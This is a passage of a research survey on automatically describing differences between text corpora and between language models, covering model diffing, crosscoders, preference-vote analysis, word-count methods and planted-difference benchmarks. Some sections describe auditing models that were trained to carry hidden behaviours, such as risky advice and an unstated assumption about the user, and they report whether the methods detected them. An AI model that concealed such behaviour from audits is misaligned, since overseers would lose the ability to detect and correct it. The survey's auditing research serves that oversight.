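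The third comparison, which had no planted difference, was between the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more tables and headings. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the increase in tables by searching for table formatting symbols, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of answers with LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The feature method reported this increase in mathematical notation directly, whereas the prompting method's output only implied it.

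### "Uses tables" or "pipe characters"

According to the prompting method, the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". According to the feature method, it uses more table syntax, specifically the pipe and hyphen characters that separate columns and headings. The descriptions were about equally accurate, at 96.5% for prompting and 95.7% for features. Three language models rated how abstract each was on a scale from 1 (about single tokens) to 5 (about general behaviour), and the averages were 3.0 for prompting and 1.33 for features.

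Average abstraction was consistently higher for the prompting method (3.8 to 4.3) than for the feature method (2.4 to 3.5). The description about connecting words shows how features can go wrong. The feature was probably active on small words inside harmful sentences, and its label included both the words and the harm. The part about harm would be more useful to a reader on its own.

Low-level descriptions have the advantage that a simple search can check them exactly, as the count of tables did, while "favours a narrative style" always needs a judge. The gap may also come from this particular autoencoder, which works on single tokens. HypotheSAEs works on embeddings of whole texts and produced labels such as "criticizes tax breaks or advantages for the wealthy". Kempf and colleagues did not test an autoencoder of that kind.

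Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy on the two retrained models. On the Gemini versions, the feature method averaged 72.3% and prompting 63.4%, so the feature method was more reliable where the differences were subtle. Both received low ratings for interestingness, between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5.

This is a weaker result for features than the toolkit paper reported. One likely reason is that the prompting method improved. The earlier method forced all the differences it listed into ten clusters, while the improved one groups similar differences regardless of direction and discards clusters without a clear direction. The toolkit paper also found the clearest advantage for features when comparing one model with nine others, a comparison Kempf and colleagues did not repeat.

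### Methods that need the model's weights

Everything so far needs only the models' answers. With access to the probabilities that two models give to each next token, one can look for the exact points where they diverge. Kempf and colleagues scored each position in an answer by

$$\frac{\text{KL}}{H_1+H_2}$$

where KL measures how far apart the two predictions are, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure how uncertain each model is. A high score means that the models disagree and that neither is merely guessing. They had both models continue the text from these points and asked a language model to describe the differences. The results were mostly about formatting, such as double instead of single dollar signs around equations.

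A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns one set of features from the internal activations of two models processing the same text, so it needs the weights of both. A feature that helps rebuild only one model's activations is a candidate difference. Training favours features that serve both models, which tends to hide such differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves some features for each model and prevents them from helping to rebuild the other's activations.

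Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. With access to the weights, they could test these labels by changing a feature's strength while the model wrote. Changing the Qwen feature switched censorship of sensitive Chinese topics on or off, and strengthening the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. This is stronger evidence than a judge's verdict because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

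Crosscoders take much more computation than prompting because each pair of models needs its own, which Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, their design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard design, but it usually also wrongly reported more features as exclusive. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one. Kempf and colleagues think that access to a model's internals could plausibly have revealed Gemma's hidden assumption about the user, but they did not test this.

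## 2024 to 2026: preferred and rejected answers as the two corpora

Companies that train chatbots collect many human choices between two answers to the same prompt. They use these choices to train reward models, which predict the answer people would pick, and to rank chatbots on sites such as Chatbot Arena. Each record holds the prompt, both answers and the vote, but usually not the voter's reason. To look for reasons, a researcher can put the chosen answers in corpus A and the rejected ones in corpus B, then describe how A differs from B.

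As in a comparison of two models, every text in A has a partner in B that answers the same prompt. But here the vote decides which side an answer belongs to, so answers from one model can appear on both sides. A trait matters only in pairs where one answer has more of it than the other. Coverage is the share of such pairs, and accuracy is the share of them in which the voter chose the answer with more of the trait. Together they give the validity, just as frequency and accuracy gave the combined score in the comparison of features with prompting:

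$$V = \text{coverage}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

A trait can be common in both preferred and rejected answers and still have little coverage. If nearly every answer is polite, few pairs differ in politeness, so we can't tell from the votes whether people value it.

The labels are also less reliable than in ordinary corpus comparison. A review of an airline is about that airline, but a vote may be careless, and another person might have voted the other way. If a random quarter of the votes went to the wrong answer, every description's validity would fall by half, and a perfect description of the voters' preferences would predict only 75% of the votes.

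### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the votes and search for the list. The best constitution is the one that lets a language model reproduce the most votes while containing at most $n$ principles, and $n$ was 5 in most of their experiments. The search has five steps:

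1. A language model reads one pair of answers and the vote, and proposes several principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair, with two differently worded prompts.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. The system keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to every pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
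5. The system drops principles that don't help to predict the votes and those relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

The ranking in step 5 is the same as ranking by validity, since dividing the difference by the number of pairs gives $V$. The main difference from the 2022 system is that the proposer reads only one pair at a time, so it can't tell which traits recur. Identifying those traits is therefore left mostly to the verifier. When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random choice of principles, agreement with the votes in one experiment fell from 66.4% to 40.8%. Showing the proposer five pairs at once instead raised agreement to 72.1%, but lowered it on two of three synthetic datasets.

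That experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with four voters each. Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 68.5% of the majority votes with a constitution and 72.6% without one, so the principles did not improve on its default judgments. After the researchers reversed all the votes, GPT-4o matched 66.4% with a constitution and 26.9% without one.

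The second result shows that the principles contain information about the votes, but perhaps not much. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles contrary to a model's usual preferences can make it choose the worse answer even when none of them applies. Reversing the choices GPT-4o makes without any principles would have matched 72.3% of the votes.

A synthetic dataset avoids this problem because the model has no strong preference to reverse. Its votes favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon over raspberry ice cream. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 86.7% of them with a constitution and 37.8% without. But the test used only 30 pairs, and the same pairs served to write the constitution and to check it.

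### A trait that identifies the model but not the vote

VibeCheck's traits correctly predicted which model wrote an answer far more often than which answer people preferred. To see how this can happen, suppose models X and Y answer 1,000 prompts, and X often ends by offering further help. Only X's answer ends this way on 600 prompts, only Y's does on 50, and both or neither do on the other 350.

If the two models' answers are the corpora, the validity of "ends by offering further help" is (600 − 50)/1,000 = 0.55. Someone who used this description to guess which model wrote which answer, and tossed a coin for the 350 ties, would be right 77.5% of the time. Suppose that, in the 650 pairs where the endings differ, voters chose the answer with the offer 330 times. If the chosen and rejected answers are the corpora, the validity is (330 − 320)/1,000 = 0.01, and guessing the votes in the same way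 would be right 50.5% of the time. Voters who didn't care about the offer would still choose the answer with it 330 or more times in over a third of such samples.

Voters can have strong preferences even when the average is near chance, because opposing preferences cancel out. If one group chose the offer in 260 of 325 pairs and another group chose it in 70 of the other 325, the total would also be 330 of 650.

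The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose nobody cares about the endings, but X makes fewer errors and wins 70% of all pairs. The answer with the offer would then win 420 + 15 = 435 of the 650 pairs, or 67%, and people would seem to want the offer. This difference would be spurious, because it arises only from X having written most of the answers with the offer.

One of the applications in *Inverse Constitutional AI* probably has this problem. It uses PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with 21 models about values and controversial topics. Participants from one region had ranked Mistral-7b unusually high. To find out why, Findeis and colleagues generated constitutions from 30 pairs in which these people had chosen Mistral-7b's answer. The constitutions favoured concise answers, and GPT-4o matched 77.2% of the votes with a constitution and 58.3% without one. But every chosen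 answer in this sample came from Mistral-7b, so a principle that described its style would score well whether or not the voters cared about style. Adding pairs in which the same people rejected Mistral-7b would help to show whether style mattered to them. Findeis and colleagues do warn that their principles show correlation and can't establish a voter's reasons.

They also looked for biases in much larger samples. The pipeline generated 400 principles, and the researchers picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

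| Trait of the answer | Dataset | Coverage | Accuracy | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly long | Chatbot Arena | 97.1% | 57.1% | 0.14 |
| Numbered list | Chatbot Arena | 45.5% | 62.3% | 0.11 |
| Numbered list | AlpacaEval | 12.2% | 73.4% | 0.06 |
| Neutral instead of informative | PRISM | 46.2% | 58.0% | 0.07 |
| Neutral instead of informative | Chatbot Arena | 10.2% | 40.8% | −0.02 |
| Definitive stance without nuance | PRISM | 31.2% | 49.1% | −0.01 |

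The last trait distinguishes the two answers in more than 2,300 PRISM pairs but predicts the vote no better than chance. A numbered list predicts the preferred answer better on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena, but it distinguishes the answers in far fewer AlpacaEval pairs.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features for the same task. Its method, WIMHF, adapts HypotheSAEs to pairs of answers by subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's and training the autoencoder on the differences. Each feature then represents a way in which two answers to the same prompt can differ, and its sign shows which answer has more of the trait. WIMHF needs only 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active on a typical pair.

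GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, then names the feature. A smaller model applies the name to 300 held-out pairs, and the method discards names that don't correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 names remain.

None of these steps uses the votes. The result is a list of what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, meaning the traits on which the answers differ enough for votes to be informative. Inverse Constitutional AI has no such list, because its proposer always knows which answer won. WIMHF adds the votes only in its last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

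$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the voter chose the first answer, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The formula includes word count because people often prefer longer answers, and many traits correlate with length. A feature that still predicts the vote after controlling for length is an expressed preference.

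Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. The table shows how much a trait changed an answer's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Trait | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (the renamed Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 |
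| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Complies with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | 12% | +1 |
| Reddit | Jokes instead of giving advice | 11% | +3 |

LMArena voters mostly preferred answers that complied with toxic requests, while HH-RLHF labelers preferred refusals. To allow a direct comparison, a model judged 12 traits on 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. A description of preferences therefore applies only to the voters and prompts it came from, and developers who mix datasets may be training on contradictory votes.

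Voters within a dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, voters choose lists over paragraphs by a wide margin overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the voters prefer paragraphs.

The description about sustainability predicts votes in Community Alignment, but it would be wrong to read it as a statement of the voters' values. Three-quarters of the voters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Model identity can't be the cause, because a single model wrote all the candidate answers in this dataset. It could be the cause in LMArena and PRISM, where the answers come from many models.

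### How much of the vote the features explain

The features predicted votes with an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained directly on the votes. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) and large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). Because the votes are noisy, an AUC of 1 is unattainable, so the reward model is a more informative comparison, although it isn't an exact upper limit.

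Some Community Alignment voters explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF had no access to these explanations. A judge model matched 60.4% of them to at least one of the four features active on the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The second figure shows that the judge was lenient, but the difference is large.

The researchers then acted on one of their findings by reversing the votes on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature for refusals was strongest and training a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and the model's other abilities did not suffer. This is good evidence that the feature identified the votes responsible for the low accuracy, although the experiment tested its values and not the sentence describing the feature.

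Movva and colleagues also compared their method, WIMHF, with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking ten traits from each on five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 traits, 43 significantly predicted the vote, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the LMArena voters' preferences for unsafe answers and for formatting, and tended to return general principles such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics". The count favours narrow traits that don't overlap, and Movva and colleagues consider the two methods complementary.

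### The same principles, applied differently

In June 2026, Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, updated the results for Inverse Constitutional AI in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They ran the method with six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. On held-out pairs, a model given the whole constitution matched 64.5% of the votes on average.

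They also tried a majority rule that anyone can follow by hand. A model first decides which answer each principle favours, and the rule then picks the answer favoured by more principles. It matched only 60.7% of the votes and agreed with the model's own choices on 73.4% of pairs.

The two procedures can disagree because a list of principles doesn't include a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Suppose the principles are to prefer concise answers, friendly answers and answers with detailed steps, and a user asks how to change a tyre. A short, friendly answer beats a detailed one by two principles to one, but a model may decide that the steps matter more here. Some of the model's accuracy therefore comes from its own judgement, which a person can't learn about by reading the constitution.

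Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and having a model rewrite mediocre ones after reading examples where they succeeded and failed. Reconstruction rose only slightly, to 65.5%, when a model read the constitution. It rose more under the majority rule, to 64.6%, so explicit counting did nearly as well as the model's judgement.

The principles remained open to interpretation. When two models both considered an original principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72–73% of the time. A single model that judged the same pairs twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Rewriting the principles did not significantly improve agreement between models.

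## Word counts against language models: the direct comparisons

Counting a word by fixed rules gives the same number whoever does it, while two language models often disagree about what a written principle means. But someone still has to work out what the counted words mean. Several researchers have run both kinds of method on the same texts, though most of these comparisons are informal. The language model also usually had information that the word-based method lacked, so it matters what the researchers held equal.

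### When an obvious difference hides the relevant one

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues compared their system with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that learns how much more often each word occurs in one corpus than in the other. For their synthetic corpus pairs, each with a planted difference and a more obvious distracting one, they looked at the five words that naive Bayes ranked as most distinctive.

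Single words were sometimes enough to identify the difference. "Yo" pointed to rap, and "rank" and "higher" were among the words that pointed to college rankings. Single words didn't help when A was in English, B was in German and the user wanted to know how the topics differed. The top words were determiners such as "the" and "die", because they identify the language far more reliably than topic words do. Single words also failed to show that some texts imitated biblical scripture, because that style lies mostly in the sentence structure.

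Both methods received the same texts, but only the language-model system received the user's goal, which naive Bayes cannot use. The goal accounts for part of the advantage, since the system found the planted difference less often without it. Someone counting words could also use the goal, for example by translating the German texts first. Zhong and colleagues didn't try this, and they reported examples of the words but no scores.

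Their system also avoids the differences that counting finds most easily. It picks texts for the proposer so that no word appears much more often on one side than on the other. With 25 texts from each corpus, the gap can be at most about six. This stops the proposer from suggesting things like "uses the word 'hey' more often". But if "refund" occurred in 15 of A's 25 reviews and 5 of B's, the system would have to replace some of those reviews, which hides part of a real difference. Zhong and colleagues see their system as a complement to the older methods, and someone who used it alone could miss differences that a word count would show.

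### Grouping texts and naming the groups

In their 2024 clustering experiments, Zhong and colleagues also ran older methods on the same texts. The table shows F1 scores for four of the five datasets and the average for all five.

| Method | AG News | DBpedia | New York Times | Wikipedia | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| K-means on embeddings | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
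| Predicates (2024 method) | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Of the two older methods, only the topic model relies on word counts, and it did worst on every dataset shown. But these scores measure only how well each method groups texts, so they don't show whether people find a topic's words harder to understand than a predicate.

The two kinds of method differ most in how they name groups. Zhong and colleagues used a topic model and their own method separately to sort questions that people had asked ChatGPT. One topic's top words were "ar prompt description detailed", and the researchers had to read the questions to learn that the users wanted prompts for an image generator. Their own method described such questions as "requesting graphic design prompts".

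"Ar" is probably the setting for an image's aspect ratio in Midjourney, an image generator. If so, it is a very reliable sign of a Midjourney request, but only to readers who know the software. The comparison was also unequal, because GPT-4o's instructions explained that the researchers wanted to know what people used the chatbot for and gave examples of good answers, while the topic model had only the questions.

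They repeated the comparison on math problems. The older procedure grouped the problems by their embeddings and listed the words that best predicted each group. One list was "asy", "draw", "axis", "operatorname" and "tabular". "Asy" marks code for drawing diagrams, and "operatorname" and "tabular" are formatting commands, so the list reflects how the problems were typeset. The language-model method returned descriptions such as "requires geometric reasoning", although geometry problems seldom contain either "geometric" or "reasoning".

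Here too, only the language model was given the goal of grouping problems by the skills they require. Removing the formatting commands before counting would have been an easy way to improve the older procedure. Zhong and colleagues also say that their five descriptions recover all five subject areas in the dataset. One match is doubtful, since it pairs "involves calculus or limits" with precalculus, which students learn before calculus.

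### Predicting clicks, parties and ratings

The comparison by Movva and colleagues is fairer, because every method had to produce 20 hypotheses and all the hypotheses were tested the same way. The topic model BERTopic did about as well overall as the 2024 method, but only one of its 23 significant findings was on headlines. The two headlines in a pair advertise the same story, so their topics are nearly the same and differences in clicks come from the wording. On the speeches, each significant finding cost about 2 cents with BERTopic, 9 cents with HypotheSAEs and $8.74 with the 2024 method. A topic model is therefore a cheap first step when two corpora differ in topic.

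Movva and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs beat every other method by at least 0.06 in F1 on synthetic data. None of those methods was a plain word count, including BERTopic, which groups texts by their embeddings. The experiment therefore can't show how many of HypotheSAEs' 45 findings a keyness test or a sparse classifier would have reached. Either would probably have found "I ask unanimous consent", which is a fixed phrase. Surprise in headlines would be harder for them to detect, because writers express it in many different words.

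### The same model with and without the corpus

A word count depends only on the texts counted, whereas a language model may also repeat what it learned in training. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics*, tried to separate what a model finds in a corpus from what it learned in training. They connected Anthropic's Claude Opus to a search engine for a corpus of 69 Project Gutenberg texts, about 5 million tokens. The model could run its own searches and frequency counts, and its only instruction was to investigate English intensifiers (words such as "very" and "utterly"). It chose 22 of them and compared their frequencies across genres and periods. The researchers then gave a similar instruction to the same model without the corpus.

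From memory alone, the model proposed six sensible hypotheses. It ranked the intensifiers correctly by frequency and predicted that "really" would be more common in informal writing, but it gave no figures and rated its confidence in any specific number as very low. With the corpus, it found that "really" occurs 352 times per million words in drama and 17 in poetry. Yu and colleagues conclude that the hypotheses came mostly from training, and that the corpus added numbers and a way to prove the hypotheses wrong.

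They also credit the corpus with a theory that the model didn't produce from memory, in which intensifiers lose their original meaning in three different ways. This evidence is weaker because the theory varies between runs. When they repeated the study with the corpus, one of the three runs produced two ways instead of three. The theory's absence from the answer without the corpus may therefore be chance.

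The model also repeated two published studies on a different corpus, of 40 million tokens. One had found that the noun "reader" became less common between 1710 and 1920:

| Occurrences of "reader" per million words | 1710–1780 | 1780–1850 | 1850–1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with search tool | 105.6 | 90.7 | 53.3 |
| Published study | about 120 | about 99 | about 52.5 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the gaps arose partly because they counted punctuation as words, but this would probably have lowered all three figures. In the other replication, the share of forms like "remember seeing", as opposed to "remember to see", rose from 5.3% to 77.1%. The published finding was also a rise, but they don't print the original study's figures beside their own. Both replications show that the model can run a count correctly when told what to count, but they don't show that it would have discovered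 either pattern.

Yu and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons of language models with corpus software. Davies (2025) found that GPT and Gemini, without access to the statistics, could list more insightful word pairings than frequency lists do. Uchida (2024) found that language models spotted broad trends well but could not match the traditional tools on exact quantitative work.

### Cost, repeatability, rare words and long texts

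Counting words takes one pass over the texts, however many words the analyst compares. Checking 60 descriptions against every text in two corpora of 17,000 texts each takes about two million calls to a language model. Babbar and colleagues include a language-model method in their toolbox for comparing datasets, but they consider an existing set of corpus statistics, including word and phrase counts, the most suitable for text.

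Unlike a count, a language-model analysis can give different results when repeated. In the three runs by Yu and colleagues, the ranking of the intensifiers never changed, but the share of adjectives after "utterly" that were negative or expressed an absence ("hopeless", "unknown") was 80%, 78% and 82%. A search found the adjectives, but the model classified each one. A linguist who independently classified 50 words mostly agreed with the model (kappa 0.83), so the classification was fairly reliable, though less so than counting.

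Counting is better at detecting rare words when the corpus is large. Suppose a word occurs once in 1% of A's 17,000 reviews and never in B's. A proposer that reads 25 random reviews from A has a 22% chance of seeing it. A keyness test counts 170 occurrences in A and none in B, which gives a $G^2$ of about 236 if the corpora are the same size. Neither method can do much with rare words in a small corpus. "Awfully" occurs only 20 times in the Gutenberg texts, and the changes in "truly" and "utterly" over time were not significant.

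Counting the words in long texts is also easier than reading them. The 2023 system cut each text off after 256 tokens before the proposer read it, so it could not propose a difference that appeared only later. Current models accept much longer prompts, but reading everything still takes more computation than counting words. The Gutenberg texts average about 73,000 tokens, and the model searched them instead of reading them in full.

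### What a mistake looks like

A mistake in a word list often looks odd, which prompts the reader to check it. For example, "pinnatifid", a botanical term for a type of lobed leaf, is among the words that most often follow "deeply" in the Gutenberg corpus. All eight occurrences come from one book by Darwin. This is the same problem as the pasted refund policy, and a reader who looks up where the word occurs will find the cause.

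Yu and colleagues write that "utterly" peaked in the medieval period and then "shrinks steadily", but their table gives 101 occurrences per million words for that period, followed by 20, 18, 74, 31, 29 and 48. The medieval figure rests on only three or four texts. A mistaken claim like this can look as sensible as a correct one, but a reader can catch the error because the counts are printed next to it.

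The groups of ChatGPT questions contain a problem that is harder to spot, because the description reads well and the problem is visible only in the example. Under requests for image prompts, the 2024 method has a subgroup for merging art styles or characters. Its example is a plot that mixes characters from the Dragon Ball cartoons with the video game Freedom Planet, which looks like a request for a story.

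### Where counting is enough, and how to combine the two

A count directly answers a question about particular words. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) tests whether students now use the favourite verbs of language models more often than before such models were available. It runs a keyness test on each model's fifty most used verbs, 97 distinct verbs in all, and corrects for the number of tests. The correction raises the $G^2$ needed for significance at the 5% level from 3.8 to about 12, so "refund" in the earlier example, which scored 10.2, would not have passed. A language model could add little here, and its answer would be less exact.

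For broader questions, word counts can find the differences and a language model can describe them. An analyst could take the highest-scoring words, give a model some texts that contain each one, and ask it for predicates to check on held-out texts. This would probably have explained "ar". It would not help with a difference such as sarcasm, which isn't tied to particular words.

Counts can also check a language model's description afterward, if what it describes has a visible marker in the text. Kempf and colleagues, for example, counted table symbols to confirm that a new Gemini version used more tables. Counts are a weaker check on topics. In *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025), a language model sorted research papers into sixteen topics, and word counts confirmed that each topic had a distinct vocabulary. This suggests that the groups are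 real, but it doesn't show that they are named accurately.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to find themes and represent each one by its typical words. They report more coherent topics than strong existing methods produce, but the reader still has to interpret the words.

A language model may also be too weak to improve on words copied from the texts. *Automated Keyword Generation Using LLMs in a High-Volume Data Virtualization Service* (2026) compares keywords that language models wrote for individual comments with keywords that simpler methods copied from the same comments. Smaller models' keywords were about as good as the copied ones, but a larger model's were closer to the correct keywords.

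## Which real differences are missed: measuring recall with planted differences

A proposer returns a list of descriptions, but the list doesn't show which differences the proposer missed. A keyness test, by contrast, scores every word in both corpora, so an analyst knows which words it covered. With real data, nobody can count the differences a proposer missed, because nobody knows all the differences.

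One rough way to estimate what the descriptions miss is to train a classifier on the same texts and see how much better it predicts the labels than they do. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this on seven real tasks, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. On new texts from the same sources, a fine-tuned classifier was 84.7% accurate and the best set of generated hypotheses 76.0%, so the hypotheses may have missed some real patterns. But on texts from other sources the hypotheses did slightly better, 78.0% against 77.3%, so part of the classifier's lead may come from quirks of the training data. Even a genuine gap wouldn't show how many differences were missed, or which ones, so experimenters plant differences instead.

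### What each design can measure

The simplest design has one known difference per problem and measures how often a system finds it. The 54 classification tasks of 2022 worked this way, and so does *DiscoveryBench* (2024), which tests whether language models can derive hypotheses from data tables, with a single answer to each question. But real corpora usually differ in several ways. Zhong and colleagues give the example of low-rated airline reviews, where complaints about hidden fees and about charges for carry-on bags could both be valid findings. On a test with one answer, a system gets no credit for finding the second.

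The test is harder when the corpora also have a more obvious difference, called a distractor, that could hide the planted one. In SYND5, the set of 300 synthetic corpus pairs that Zhong and colleagues built in 2023, all of A's texts differ from all of B's on the distractor (for example, A is in English and B is in French), while only 60–100% of the texts in each corpus have the planted property. Even the weakest planted difference is much larger than the difference in complaints about legroom, so a good score on SYND5 wouldn't mean that a system finds small differences.

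By planting several differences, experimenters can measure whether a system reports the easy ones at the expense of the rest. The number of descriptions the system returns then limits recall. If it returns five, it can recover at most five of eight planted differences, unless one description covers more than one difference.

The fourth design compares a model with a copy that the experimenters have trained to behave differently. This is closest to a real audit, but the training also has side effects, such as shorter answers. A system that reports a side effect has found a real difference that isn't on the experimenters' list. Each altered model is also only one trial. Kempf and colleagues had two such models, and their methods found the risky advice in one and missed the assumption about the user's gender in the other. One success in two trials is compatible with a true success rate from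 1% to 99%.

### How many texts the proposer reads

Some differences are missed before the proposer has any chance to describe them, because no text in its sample shows them. If a trait occurs in a share $p$ of A and never in B, the chance that a random sample of $n$ texts from A contains at least one example is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a trait in 5% of A, this is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% with five texts and 64% with twenty. One example may not be enough, since the proposer can't tell a recurring trait from an oddity of one text. The chance of at least two examples is

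$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

which is only 26% with twenty texts. To have a 95% chance of two examples, the proposer would need 93 texts.

| Share of A with the trait | At least one in 5 texts | At least one in 20 | At least two in 20 | At least two in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 93% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 26% | over 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 2% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.02% | 2% |

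These are favourable cases, because B never has the trait. Suppose instead that the trait occurs in 10% of A and 5% of B, and the proposer reads twenty texts from each. The sample from A will contain more examples of it 61% of the time, but the sample from B will contain more 17% of the time, which would suggest a difference in the wrong direction.

The systems of 2022 and 2023 read few texts but chose them with a classifier. If the only difference between corpora A and B is a trait found in 5% of A, the classifier will be most confident about the texts that have it, so the proposer will read plenty of them. Choosing texts this way helps much less when there is also a more obvious difference. If A is in English and B is in French, the classifier can be certain about every text, and its most confident choices may contain no more examples of the trait than a random sample would.

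### Longer prompts and more batches

Current models can read hundreds of short texts in one prompt, which removes most of the problem for traits found in 5% of texts. For rarer traits, the way the texts are divided among prompts matters. Suppose a proposer reads 200 texts from A, and 1% of A has the trait. The chance that some prompt contains at least two examples is 60% if all 200 texts are in one prompt, 16% if they are in ten prompts of twenty, and 4% if they are in forty prompts of five.

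Dividing the texts does less harm if a later step pools what the model notices in each prompt, as the clustering step does in the prompting method of Kempf and colleagues. The harmful advice showed up in 3.4% of held-out prompts, so it probably also showed up in about 34 of the 1,000 prompts that the method read. If VibeCheck's proposer had been given 60 of those prompts at random, in twelve batches of five, the behaviour would have had an 87% chance of appearing at least once but only a 12% chance of appearing twice in the same batch.

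More texts don't help if the proposer overlooks what is in them, as sometimes happened with the ten texts hidden among 990 others. A model asked for ten differences will tend to list the ten most obvious, however many texts it reads. Stating the user's goal, or searching again for what earlier descriptions failed to explain, can help it find less obvious ones. But no number of samples would help with a case like Gemma's hidden assumption, which hardly showed in the answers.

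### HypoGeniC and HypoBench

Liu and colleagues also built synthetic datasets, which give the most detailed evidence on how recall falls as differences become harder to find. They mainly tested HypoGeniC, the 2024 method used as a baseline for HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC uses only the dataset, while a later version, HypoRefine, was designed to use published research as well, according to the PyPI page for their software, *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*.

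In HypoBench, HypoGeniC starts with hypotheses that a language model writes from ten labelled examples. It then works through 200 training examples, keeping a reward score for each hypothesis. The scores balance using hypotheses that already look plausible against searching for new ones. HypoGeniC retains at most 20 hypotheses at a time.

The synthetic tasks include predicting a person's vote from a tweet and a student's admission to college from a list of grades and achievements. For the tweets, a language model wrote phrases such as "champions gun rights" and templates to put them in. A formula with random weights then assigned the voter labels, and the researchers turned the weights into sentences that served as the correct answers. For college admission, a decision tree assigned the labels. The researchers could vary how many features matter, how many combine in one rule, the share of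 wrong labels (up to 30%), and the number of irrelevant features (up to ten).

Their score is the hypothesis discovery rate,

$$\text{HDR}=D\times R$$

where $D$ is the share of planted features that the generated hypotheses mention, and $R$, from 0 to 1, is how correctly they state each feature's effect. (The paper abbreviates $D$ as FDR, for feature discovery rate, which has nothing to do with the false discovery rate.) GPT-4o judged both parts.

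The table shows HypoGeniC's HDR, in per cent, with four language models. The last model is a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

| Difficulty | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (Llama-70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, correct labels, no distractors | 75.0 | 81.3 | 87.5 | 93.8 |
| Rules that combine two features | – | 93.8 | 100 | – |
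| Rules that combine three or four features | – | – | – | 38.8 |
| More wrong labels | 36.2 | – | – | 40.0 |
| More distractors | 41.7 | – | – | 38.3 |

The 38.8% for complex rules was the best result of any model. Too small a sample probably doesn't explain the low scores on college admission, because every text there states all the relevant features. More likely, the models have trouble working out which of the stated features matter.

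The scoring also makes complex rules look harder to recover than they are. If students need both an A in maths and two publications to be admitted, the hypothesis that students with an A in maths are admitted gets 0.5 for $R$. With four conditions, one correct condition would get about a quarter of the credit. Most systems that describe corpus pairs return single predicates, so they could list all four conditions separately and still score poorly, although a reader would have learned most of the rule.

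The next table shows averages over all levels of difficulty for GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest average HDR with HypoGeniC.

| Method | Features mentioned ($D$) | Effect stated correctly ($R$) | HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data, only the task description | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
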